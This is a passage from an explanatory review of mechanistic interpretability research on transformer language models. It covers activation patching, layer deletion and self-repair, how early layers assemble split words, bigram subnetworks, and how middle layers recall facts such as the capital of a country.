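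The 0.8 means that the hidden state at " is" after layer 20 contains something that distinguishes the two prompts, and that later layers use it to choose the answer. Layer 20 may not have put it there, because a hidden state is the running total of everything before it. To measure a single layer's contribution, the researcher has to copy only what that layer adds. The result also doesn't show whether the hidden state contains the country or already contains the city.

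A null result such as the 0.1 is harder to interpret. The hidden state at " France" may still encode the country after layer 20, but changing it has little effect if attention has already copied the relevant information to the last position. Another part of the model may also supply the same information. Patching can only detect what differs between the two prompts. The word "capital" is essential to the answer, but copying its hidden state between these two runs changes nothing, since both prompts contain it.

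The copy can also go from the altered run into the clean one. Restoring a clean value in the altered run tests whether one part is enough to bring the answer back, while breaking that part in the clean run tests whether the answer depends on it. The results can differ. If two attention heads both carry the country to the last position and either is enough, restoring one recovers most of the effect, but breaking one changes almost nothing. Resample ablation breaks a part of the clean run by copying in its value from a run on an unrelated text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) treats this as a form of activation patching.

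### Deleting layers from real models

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted and swapped whole layers. The June 2025 revision of their paper covers 16 models from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Microsoft's Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The models range from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all small by current standards. The main deletion and swapping results come from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. For each deleted layer and each swapped pair, the team ran the model on a million tokens from the Pile and compared its output with that of the intact model.

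With a layer missing or out of place, the models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy without retraining. That range must exclude the first layer, where both interventions were catastrophic in every model. The paper defines relative accuracy as the share of top-ranked tokens that stay the same, so an unchanged wrong guess counts as kept. If the range uses this definition, one intervention changes 5–28% of top guesses. This is a small loss for networks that weren't trained to work with a layer missing, but 28% is hardly negligible.

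Swapping two neighbouring layers in the middle of the stack did less harm than deleting one of them. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some of these layers' operations can run in either order. They also ran three standard benchmarks on all 16 models and found a similar pattern, with the worst damage at the two ends of the stack.

When the first layer was missing or swapped, the output became a very flat distribution, with the probability spread over much of the vocabulary rather than concentrated on one constant token. Belrose and colleagues had already reported an extreme version of this pattern from a smaller deletion test, in which only the first layer was crucial. Removing any other layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

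Swapping the last two layers affected the model families differently. In some models it was about as destructive as disturbing the first layer, while GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. The main experiment covered only GPT-2 and Pythia, so the badly affected models were presumably Pythia models. Lad and colleagues don't isolate the cause of such differences. In another comparison, where GPT-2's late attention layers also looked more redundant than Pythia's, they suggest that the number of layers matters. GPT-2 XL divides 1.5 billion parameters among 48 layers, while Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers, so each GPT-2 XL layer probably does a smaller share of the computation.

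### The four proposed stages

From these results and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that a prediction passes through four stages:

| Stage | Proposed work | Claimed signature |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | combines neighbouring tokens into words and names | deletion and swapping are catastrophic; attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | builds up features of meaning from the context | probes and patching find more and more, but the next token is still open |
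| Prediction ensembling | turns those features into candidate next tokens | neurons that promote particular tokens appear; entropy starts to fall |
| Residual sharpening | removes leftover features and finalises the distribution | neurons that suppress tokens appear; MLP outputs grow; entropy falls further |

The four-stage hypothesis is a compromise between two older views. In the iterative inference view, every layer moves the hidden state a little closer to the final prediction, so neighbouring layers do overlapping work. In the circuit view, particular components have particular jobs. The hypothesis holds that neighbouring layers within a stage do similar work and that the stages have a fixed order. This is consistent with results from centred kernel alignment, a measure of similarity between the outputs of different layers, in which neighbouring layers form blocks.

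Part of the evidence for feature engineering comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden states to decide whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. In all five model families, the probe's accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then declined. Accuracy was never high (roughly 52% to 64% in the plots, against 50% for guessing), so the argument depends on its rise and fall across layers.

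In the same layers, the logit lens returned distributions with high entropy. Lad and colleagues conclude that the features are present but the model has not yet turned them into a prediction. From about the midpoint on, entropy and the KL divergence from the final output both decline steadily. (Lad and colleagues once describe the KL divergence in the early and middle layers as low, but this is probably a slip because it is hard to reconcile with the decline.) However, the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, so it could account for some of the apparent boundary between the second and third stages.

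A swapping experiment on Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL provides evidence for that boundary without a lens. The team compared what each MLP added to the stream before and after the swap. In the layers they assign to feature engineering, an MLP that ran one place early produced output closer to the usual output of the MLP it had replaced than to its own. In the second half of the network, a displaced MLP still produced its own usual output, which had little in common with its neighbours'. We'd expect this if the earlier MLPs refine a shared result and the later ones are specialised.

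For the last stage, the team repeated layers instead of removing them. They ran each layer in a block of five twice in a row, so the order became 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and so on. Repeating blocks from the second half of the network consistently lowered the entropy of the output below that of the intact model. Repeats at around 80–90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores, which the paper's appendix shows for Qwen 2.5 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings. Late layers seem to sharpen the distribution, but the experiment doesn't establish that they do it by removing obsolete features. Repeating layers that simply raise the leading token's score would also lower the entropy.

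Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as approximate and accept that several stages may occur in one layer. They also warn that their curves are averages and that individual tokens may follow different paths. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, the version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, is slightly more cautious. Its abstract calls the four stages a hypothesis, whereas the June text also called them a framework. The abstract also renames the last stage "residual calibration".

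### Why removing a part may do little harm

Some of the robustness comes from the residual stream. Deleting a layer removes one term from a long sum and leaves a direct path around the gap. The three-word model survives the loss of any single layer for this reason alone, since its layers can't adjust to a change in their input. In a real model, deleting a layer also changes what later layers add, because they compute their additions from whatever reaches them.

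McGrath and colleagues measured this reaction in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is baseball, and recorded the logit of the model's top token. For each layer, they compared the direct effect, meaning how much the layer's own output adds to that logit at the unembedding, with the change in the logit when an ablation replaces that output.

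In the three-word model, a layer's ablation effect and direct effect are always the same size. In a real network, the ablation effect should be larger, because later layers also lose the ablated layer's output as input. In the Chinchilla model, it was smaller for most prompts and layers. When the researchers ablated attention in layer 18, for example, attention in layer 20 contributed more to the top token than in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

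The late MLPs also reacted to the ablation. They normally lower the logit of the leading token, and they lowered it less once the ablated attention layer no longer raised it. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, a training method that disables random parts of a network, so dropout cannot explain such backup behaviour.

Rushing and Nanda looked at single attention heads on ordinary text, and defined self-repair as

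$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

where both changes come from ablating the head. Suppose a head gives the correct token 0.5 points. Ablating it removes those points, so its direct effect changes by about −0.5. If the token's logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. Over a million tokens of the Pile, many heads in Pythia-1B showed repair of this kind, and so did later heads in models of other families.

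Repair is seldom complete and varies widely between tokens. For the same head in Pythia-410M, repair could be close to zero on one token and exceed the head's original contribution on another, so that the model predicted better without the head. A fixed correction, such as adding 70% to every measured effect, would therefore not recover a part's true importance.

Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed repair. Pythia models run attention and the MLP of a layer in parallel, so no other component comes after those heads. What remains is the final normalisation, which divides the stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. If the ablation shortens the stream, the new divisor $S'$ is smaller, and everything still in the stream counts for more:

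$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If the correct token has a logit of 10, a head supplies 0.5 of it, and removing that head shrinks the stream by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The loss is nearly 40% smaller than the head's contribution of 0.5, although no other component behaves differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30% of self-repair. Rescaling can't put a displaced word back in first place, but it can make the loss look smaller in studies that measure logits or probabilities.

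The size of the effect depends on the type of ablation. Rushing and Nanda ablated one last-layer head in Pythia-160M and examined the tokens that the head helped most. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the model, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had been supporting that token.

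Neighbouring layers also interact in the intact model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that in five of seven open model families, each layer systematically counteracts part of what the previous layer added. This happens on nearly all tokens, most strongly on punctuation and numbers, and its strength depends on the earlier layer's output. Deleting a layer from such a model leaves the next layer with less to counteract, so the output may change little even though the deleted layer wrote a large vector.

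### From robustness to stages

All of this means that a small change after deleting a layer is weaker evidence that the layer does little. It would also be unsurprising to observe some extra sensitivity to deletion at both ends even if there were no four stages and all layers did the same kind of work. This is because many later layers can compensate for the loss of a middle layer, but only the normalisation follows the last layer, and an error in the first layer passes to every other layer.

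The deletion results also distinguish only two or three parts of the network, not four: the first layer, a long middle that tolerates deletion and, in some models, the last layer. Feature engineering and prediction ensembling both fall in the middle part, so the evidence for a boundary between them comes entirely from the probes, the lens, the neuron counts and the comparison of displaced MLPs. The MLP comparison seems to be the best of this evidence, though it covers only two models.

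Lad and colleagues chose zero ablation so that their deletions would match their swaps. This choice is probably most problematic at the first layer, which they argue is better understood as an extension of the embedding because it moves the vector into the coordinates that the rest of the network uses. Without it, the second layer receives input unlike anything it received in training, so we would expect a flat output whatever the first layer's job is. Repeating the test with mean or resample ablation would help separate the effect of losing the first layer's function from the effect of giving the second layer unfamiliar input.

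Belrose and colleagues point to earlier work on ResNets, image-recognition networks that also add each layer's output to a running total. ResNets also tolerate the loss of most layers but depend heavily on the first, even though they have no word fragments to combine. This parallel counts against reading the collapse as a sign of detokenization in particular.

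## The first layers: recognising input words and making first guesses

Deleting the first layer ruins a model's predictions, but this doesn't show what the layer does. Testing whether early layers combine fragments into words requires a more selective experiment that changes the fragments and leaves every layer in place.

The embedding of a single-token word already stands for the whole word, so the model doesn't need to combine any pieces. If the input instead contains "poor" as two tokens, " po" and "or", neither token's embedding stands for the whole word. The position of " po" can't attend to "or", which comes later, so if the model builds a vector for "poor", it has to do so at the position of "or".

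### Splitting words that have their own token

Busigin and Pinter ran their comparison of intact and artificially split words mainly on Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 32 layers. Their measure, which they call canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the hidden states of the two versions at the last position:

$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\big(h_{30}^{\text{split}},\, h_{30}^{\text{intact}}\big)$$

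It is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so layer 30 is the second to last. They avoided the last layer because it reshapes the hidden state for the output.

Splits with higher canonicity also tend to preserve the model's next-token prediction. The top next token was the same as after the intact word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth. For example, when "advanced" is split into " ad" and "vanced", the model predicts much the same continuations as after the intact token, such as "technology". When it is split into " advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

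### Attention brings the first piece, the MLP combines it with the last

To find which part of the model combines the pieces of a split word, Busigin and Pinter built pairs of split words that share one piece. In each pair, the model combines one word's pieces successfully but not the other's. For example, " po" and "or" end up close to the intact "poor" (canonicity 0.91), but " err" and "or" end up far from "error" (0.48). Other pairs share the first piece, such as " fo" and "lder" (0.94) with " fo" and "od" (0.51).

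In "poor" and "error", the last position starts from the same embedding, that of "or", so any difference between the two runs must come from the earlier position through attention. In "folder" and "food", attention reads from the same first piece in both runs, so the difference should arise when the model processes the last piece. The last piece also supplies the query and could change the attention weights, but the outputs of layer-1 attention were nearly the same within pairs that share a first piece, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95.

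The next experiment copied the output of one part at a time from the successful run into the failed one, and measured how close the failed run came to the successful run's word. For example, copying the layer-1 attention output from the run on " po" and "or" into the run on " err" and "or" should push the second run towards "poor". Over 6,409 pairs of this type, this patch raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69. The successful splits reached 0.91, so the patch closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single attention or MLP output at any layer. The same patch with a vector from an unrelated word closed 8%. Using the successful run's vector also raised the share of runs with the same top next token as the intact word from 3.5% to 27.6%.

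Attention also moves information between ordinary words, so the effect might not be specific to word fragments. To test this, Busigin and Pinter repeated the patch on sequences like "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that suits both cases, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for these sequences and 50.8% for split words.

For pairs like "folder" and "food", patching layer-1 attention closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the output of the layer-1 MLP closed 53%. So attention carries a signal from the first piece, and the MLP combines this signal with the last piece. This work starts early, in layer 1, which is the second layer of the stack.

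Three of the layer's 32 attention heads carry most of the signal. One closes 17% of the gap alone and the other two close 7% together, but all three close 39%, so they work jointly. Their effect comes from the values they take from the first piece, since patching the queries, the keys or the attention weights changes almost nothing. The vectors these heads write point only slightly towards the embedding of the intact word (a cosine similarity of 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads), so they don't deliver a finished word.

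Setting the layer-1 MLP's output to zero at the last piece lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, and zeroing the layer-0 MLP's output lowered it about as much. Removing an MLP beyond layer 3 left canonicity above 0.93. The layer-0 MLP therefore contributes too. Patching didn't show this, presumably because that step is equally necessary for successful and failed splits.

### Longer words and other models

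Busigin and Pinter also split words into as many as six pieces. They compared splits that differ only in the first piece and patched the whole hidden state at the last position, one layer at a time. The patch closed 80% of the gap at layer 2 for two pieces, at layer 5 for three and at layer 6 for six. The third piece therefore delays this point by three layers, and each further piece delays it by less than one.

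The distance to the differing piece matters as well as the number of pieces. When two three-piece words differ in the middle instead of at the start, the patch reaches 80% at layer 3 rather than layer 5. Replacing the hidden states at the positions in between with those from the failed run lowered canonicity at the last piece by up to 9% for three-piece words and 21% for five-piece words. Each position mattered for only two or three layers, starting about one layer later for each step along the word, so part of the signal from the first piece passes from position to position. Disturbing all the intermediate positions at once did 1.4 to 1.6 times as much damage as the sum of disturbing them one by one, which suggests that they can partly replace each other.

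The same division between attention and MLP appeared in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. How many layers it takes depends on the model:

| Model | Position encoding | Layers | 80% of gap, two pieces | 80% of gap, four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | rotary | 28 | layer 1 | layer 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | rotary | 32 | layer 2 | layer 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | rotary | 26 | layer 2 | layer 5 |
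| Pythia 410M | rotary | 24 | layer 3 | layer 6 |
| Pythia 1B | rotary | 16 | layer 3 | layer 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | rotary | 32 | layer 3 | layer 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | layer 5 | layer 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | learned absolute | 24 | layer 5 | layer 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | learned absolute | 36 | layer 7 | layer 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned absolute | 48 | layer 7 | layer 17 |
| OPT 1.3B | learned absolute | 24 | layer 7 | layer 11 |
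| OPT 6.7B | learned absolute | 32 | layer 10 | layer 14 |

Learned absolute positions are trained position vectors like those that GPT-2 adds to its embeddings. Rotary models instead rotate queries and keys by an angle that grows with position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, the attention score is

$$(R_i\,q_i)^\top (R_j\,k_j) = q_i^\top R_{j-i}\,k_j$$

so position affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens. ALiBi, the method in BLOOM, subtracts a penalty proportional to that distance. Busigin and Pinter put the range at 1–5 layers for rotary models and 5–10 for learned absolute positions. They suggest that a rotary head can pick out "the token just before this one" in a single step, whereas the other models first have to work out relative position from two absolute ones. They haven't tested this explanation.

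The pattern is striking, though it comes from only twelve models. Model size seems an unlikely cause, since the three Pythia models all need the same number of layers even though the largest has seventeen times as many parameters as the smallest. GPT-J needs four fewer layers than GPT-Neo, which has the same tokenizer and training data but a different position encoding. Still, these models differ in many other ways, and the researchers had to accept much smaller gaps between successful and failed splits in some models than in others. Training two models that differ only in position encoding would show whether it causes the difference.

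GPT-2's weights give some idea of what its first attention layer contributes. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, worked out the attention scores of that layer without running the model on any text. The input at position $i$ is a token vector $e_i$ plus a position vector $p_i$, divided by a scale $\sigma_i$. Multiplying out the score for the pair $i$ and $j$ gives six terms:

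$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top + p_i W e_j^\top + e_i W p_j^\top}{\sigma_i\sigma_j} + \frac{b\,e_j^\top + b\,p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ come from the head's query and key weights. The first term depends only on the two tokens, so we can compute it for every pair in the vocabulary. In one head, the earlier token with the highest score for "tarian" is "Liber". In two heads, the highest-scoring partner of "iens" is " sap". One of these two heads also links " Jackson" to " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael", so it seems to handle names as well as words. The position-only terms favour nearby tokens. Together, the two kinds of term direct attention to tokens that are both close and likely partners.

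GPT-2 therefore has suitable attention heads in its first layer, but in Busigin and Pinter's tests, the two larger GPT-2 models had closed only 2.3% of the gap after layer 1. Finding the right token to combine is evidently only a small part of assembling a word, although the comparison isn't exact because Kamoda and colleagues studied a smaller GPT-2.

### Predicting which splits will fail

If early layers do most of the assembly, their hidden states should show whether it will succeed. Busigin and Pinter sorted split words by canonicity, kept the top and bottom fifths, and averaged the early hidden states of each group. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction:

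$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}} \rVert}$$

The dot product of a new hidden state with $\hat d$ then predicts whether the split succeeds. AUROC measures the quality of these predictions as the probability that a randomly chosen successful split gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failed one, so random guessing would score 0.5. At layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, the predictions scored 0.94 on words without context and 0.97 on words in Wikipedia sentences. A direction fitted on isolated words still scored 0.91 on other words in sentences. Across the twelve models, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 without context and from 0.86 to 0.99 with it.

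These scores would be lower for a random sample of words, because the test leaves out the middle 60%, where success and failure are hardest to tell apart. Even so, a program could use such a predictor to flag a badly assembled input word before the model produces any output.

### Earlier evidence for an inner vocabulary

Before this, researchers knew roughly where detokenization happens but not which parts of the model carry it out. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) also artificially split single-token words, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer of Llama 2 7B, they found the input embedding closest to the last piece's hidden state. From about layer 8 on, this was often the intact word's embedding, with a peak of more than 80% around layer 15. For 93.2% of words, the intact word's embedding was the closest in at least one layer.

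Words that really have no token of their own need a different test, because they have no embedding to compare with. Kaplan and colleagues inserted the hidden state of the word's last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. With hidden states from layers 5–7, the model wrote out all the tokens of the original word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a state as input. Most words became fully readable after 3–5 layers, but some took up to 15, and about 23% never became readable.

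An artificially split word becomes readable only from about layer 8, although the patching experiments place most of the assembly at layers 1 and 2. These results are compatible because the two methods test different things. A patch at layer 2 succeeds if the hidden state contains enough information for later layers to finish the word. Reading the word from the nearest embedding requires the hidden state to represent the finished word in the coordinates of the input embeddings, which may happen later or not at all.

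Kaplan and colleagues describe the process as looking words up in an inner lexicon. Their main evidence is an ablation in which they removed only the MLP outputs that resembled the intact word, found in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could read from the hidden state fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little or no effect. They also asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two. It answered 88% correctly with nothing removed, 74% after random removals and 41% after targeted ones.

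Busigin and Pinter dispute the comparison with a lookup. They multiplied the output of the layer-1 MLP by factors from 0 to 4, and canonicity rose smoothly up to a factor of 1, then declined. They argue that looking up a stored entry would have produced a jump. This test doesn't seem decisive, because they scaled the MLP's output, after any lookup would have happened. Half of a stored vector would also give an intermediate result. Gradually changing the MLP's input from one word to another would be a better test.

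Other evidence comes from information that disappears from the hidden states. Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into " n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to recover the current token and its neighbours from a hidden state. At the last token of a name like "Star Wars", the probes became much worse at recovering both the earlier tokens and the last token itself, although the researchers had expected the hidden state there to contain information about "Star". The same happened for words of several tokens but not for most other tokens. The drop occurs in the early layers, and they report that the information is harder to recover around layer 10.

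They interpret this as a trace of the model replacing the pieces with a representation of the whole. However, a linear probe can fail even if the information is still present in another form. The effect is also a poor way to list a model's inner vocabulary. A search for it in Wikipedia text recovered about 1,800 sequences from Llama 2 7B. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but they made up less than 2% of all such words and names in the text.

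### Recovering words from single letters

The most extreme split gives the model every character as a separate token. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, did this with four question-answering tests and three chat models. They applied the input embedding matrix to the hidden states and counted an original token as recovered if it was among the top five at any position. For each model, the table gives the range over the four tests, using the layer with the highest recovery:

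| Model | Tokens recovered | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.7–96.8% | 3.5–7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.1–55.4% | 2.3–9.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.9–71.2% | 30.8–35.8 |

Gemma recovers almost everything and loses little accuracy. Qwen loses about as little but recovers the least, while Llama recovers more than Qwen and loses about a third of all answers. The highest recovery at any layer is therefore a poor predictor of how much accuracy different models lose. Perhaps Qwen represents some words in a form that this method misses. Qwen recovers 86% of two-character tokens but only 39% of those with five or more characters. Yang and colleagues found a clearer relationship within model families, where larger models recovered more words in early layers and lost less accuracy. On one test, Qwen's loss fell from 24.5 points with 1.5 billion parameters to 2.3 with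 7 billion.

To test whether the models use the recovered words, the team removed the component along each word's output embedding from the hidden states at that word's letters. Accuracy dropped sharply when removal started in early layers but hardly changed when it started in late ones. In Llama, only about a quarter of the words are readable in the early layers, yet removing them there greatly reduced accuracy. Most of the rest become readable in middle to late layers, where removal has little effect, probably because the model has passed the word's meaning on to other positions by then.

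Yang and colleagues also prevented the letters of a word from attending to each other in the first five layers, and recovery fell in all three models. This is the same dependence on early attention that Busigin and Pinter found for larger fragments. (As Yang and colleagues define it, their mask also stops each letter from attending to itself, so it removes slightly more than the exchange between letters.)

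### Predicting the next word from the current token

When the model fails to combine the pieces of a split word, it seems to base its first guess about the next word on the last piece alone. In the case of "advanced", the last piece is "d", and "raft" is a reasonable continuation of it.

A bigram prediction depends only on the current token, so a table of how often each token follows each other token is enough to make one. After "New", it would favour " York", whatever the rest of the sentence is about. *Bigram Subnetworks* describes a search for the weights that make bigram predictions inside trained GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to a billion parameters.

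The search leaves all the weights as they are and trains a mask $M$, with one number between 0 and 1 for each weight. During training, these numbers move towards 0 (the weight is off) or 1 (the weight is on). The loss is

$$\text{loss}(M) = \text{CrossEntropy}\big(P_{\text{bigram}},\, \text{model}_M\big) + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert M \rVert_1}{|M|}$$

The first term is small when the masked model's predictions match the bigram probabilities. The second term is the share of weights that stay on, so a higher $\lambda$ forces the mask to keep fewer weights. The embedding, unembedding and normalisation weights are always on.

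Surprisal is the negative log probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next. In Pythia-1B, the surprisal of a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings had a correlation of 0.959 with true bigram surprisal. The full model's correlation was only 0.632, because it uses much more than the current token. In every model, the match stopped improving once the subnetwork had roughly 10 million weights, regardless of the model's size. The subnetworks have more of their weights in the first MLP than in any other part of the model, which makes sense because predicting from the current token alone doesn't require information from other positions.

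The linear maps mentioned earlier measure the first layer's turn towards the next token. In GPT-2 Large, the median rotation needed to get back to the input embeddings rises from 0 to 56.2 degrees at this layer, and the rotation needed to reach the final hidden states falls from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. The bigram subnetworks reproduce much of this turn, while random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each part of the model reproduce far less of it.

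Finding such a subnetwork isn't conclusive on its own, since a search over a billion weights can find many things. The method even found fairly good bigram subnetworks in untrained models, especially when they were given a trained model's embeddings. Removing the subnetwork gives more convincing evidence. Without it, a model writes incoherent text that repeats a single frequent token, whereas removing a random subnetwork of the same size and layout has almost no effect. Much of the damage from deleting the first layer may therefore come from losing the bigram subnetwork, which contains fewer than 0.2% of the weights in the models that *Bigram Subnetworks* studied.

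But removing these weights doesn't show why they matter. The model may need the bigram prediction as a starting point for later layers to adjust. Or it may need the first layer's rotation, because later layers work in the rotated coordinates, and the bigram prediction is a by-product. These explanations are hard to separate because the same weights produce both the prediction and the rotation.

A second search suggests that predicting bigrams is at least a good use of limited capacity. This time the researchers trained masks to match the full model's output. As they forced these masks to keep fewer weights, the remaining network behaved more like a bigram table than like the full model. In Pythia-1B, one of these subnetworks contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork's weights, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance.

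The bigram study and the word-splitting study both include GPT-2 Large, so we can compare the timing. The model's first layer turns the hidden state towards the next token, but a word split into two pieces is not 80% assembled until layer 7. The model therefore starts predicting the next word before it has finished recognising the current one. Lad and colleagues allow for overlap between their four stages, and the overlap seems considerable in models with learned absolute positions.

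### Why the first guesses are common words

Gupta and colleagues cut Wikipedia paragraphs at random word boundaries and used the tuned lens to record the top guesses after each layer of four models. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens, such as " the" and " of", made up more than 75% of the top guesses after the first layer, but about a third of the final predictions and 23–25% of the text.

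It may seem strange that common words are so much more common among the guesses than in the text. But a good guess is the single most probable word, and common words win more often when less information is available. Suppose that a third of all contexts call for a colour, a third for a number and a third for a city. In each context, " the" has a probability of 0.3, one particular content word has 0.4, and many rare words share the rest:

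| Context | " the" | " red" | " ten" | " Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| number | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| city | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| unknown | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

In this example, " the" makes up 30% of the text. If we don't know the context, we should always guess " the", because any one of the content words would be right only 13% of the time. If we do know the context, we should never guess " the", and we'll be right 40% of the time.

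The same holds if the model gives a probability to every word instead of picking one. With $f_v$ for the frequency of word $v$ and $q_v$ for its predicted probability, the average loss without any context is

$$-\sum_v f_v \log q_v = H(f) + D_{KL}(f\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy $H(f)$ doesn't depend on the prediction, and the KL divergence is zero only when $q = f$. So the best prediction gives each word a probability equal to its frequency, with the most common word ranked first.

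Pythia's first layer has access to the current token and some of its context. Common words can dominate even in a layer that makes bigram predictions, because the most likely token after most nouns is a comma, a full stop or a word like " of". After a few tokens, like "New", one rarer continuation stands out.

Gupta and colleagues believe that training produces this policy. That is plausible but not obvious, because the loss depends only on the last layer's output and so doesn't directly reward a good guess at layer 1. It does reward good early guesses indirectly, since everything the early layers add to the stream reaches the unembedding unless a later layer cancels it. The policy may also be partly an artifact of the tuned lens. Gupta and colleagues' checks made this less likely but didn't rule it out.

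Most first guesses change by the final layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the final prediction differs from the first-layer guess about 80% of the time when that guess is one of the ten most common tokens, and almost every time when it is outside the hundred most common. Llama 3 8B shows a similar pattern. Tokens outside the thousand most common make up about 10% of early guesses, and their share roughly quadruples by the last layer.

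The 20% of common guesses that match the final prediction are probably more than luck. If the first layer always guessed the same common word, it would match only as often as that word is the final prediction. The ten most common tokens together account for a third of final predictions, so one of them alone is unlikely to reach 20%. But a match doesn't mean that the prediction settled at the first layer, because a different word may have ranked first in some of the layers in between.

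## The middle layers: finding what the next word should mean

To continue "The capital of France is" with " Paris", the model has to combine "capital" with "France", add a fact that the prompt doesn't contain, and move the result to the last position. Researchers mostly study this step with factual prompts, because these have one right answer, often a single token. They divide each prompt into a subject (France) and a relation (the capital of), and call the answer the attribute.

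### From " France" to " Paris" in three steps

Most later work starts from the account in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which studied the 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J using about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. In this account, the early layers first add facts about France to the vector at " France", perhaps its language, continent and capital. Attention then carries the relation to " is", so the vector there encodes that the next word should be a capital. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use this information to extract the capital from the vector at " France" and write it into the stream at " is".

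The evidence for this order comes from blocking attention. Setting the attention score between two positions to −∞ makes the attention weight zero. Geva and colleagues did this for the last position, in a window of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and moved the window up through the layers. When the last position couldn't attend to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt lowered the probability by 35–45%, and the layers where this mattered most were earlier. So information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject does, even in prompts with a different word order.

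To see what the vector at the subject contains, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens at the subject's last token and took the top 50 tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, these included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". The team then counted how many of the 50 occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of the subject's input embeddings gave only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of the related words come from the layers. The team also set the outputs of attention or of the MLPs at this position to zero and found that the early MLPs were the main source.

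The last step was more surprising because the heads that extract the attribute often encode links between particular subjects and attributes in their own weights, so attention does more than move information between tokens. Geva and colleagues observed this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions.

Word order and the choice of model limit how far this account applies to " Paris". In "Beats Music is owned by", an example from the paper, the relation comes after " Music", so the vector there can't depend on it. The model has to collect facts at " Music" before the relation determines which one is needed. In "The capital of France is", the vector at " France" can already draw on "capital", so it could single out the city before the last position reads anything. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLPs play the key part in GPT-type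 models, but models based on Qwen hold factual associations more in attention than in the MLPs.

### First the country, then its capital

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked only at the last position and read it with the logit lens after every layer. Their prompts begin with a solved example. One asks for the capital of Somalia, answers "Mogadishu", and then asks for the capital of Poland. In a second version, a sentence at the start of the prompt already states both capitals. The top tokens in the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium were:

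| Layer (from 0) | Answer not in the prompt | Answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | St | St |
| 15 | Poland | St |
| 16–18 | Poland | Warsaw |
| 19–23 | Warsaw | Warsaw |

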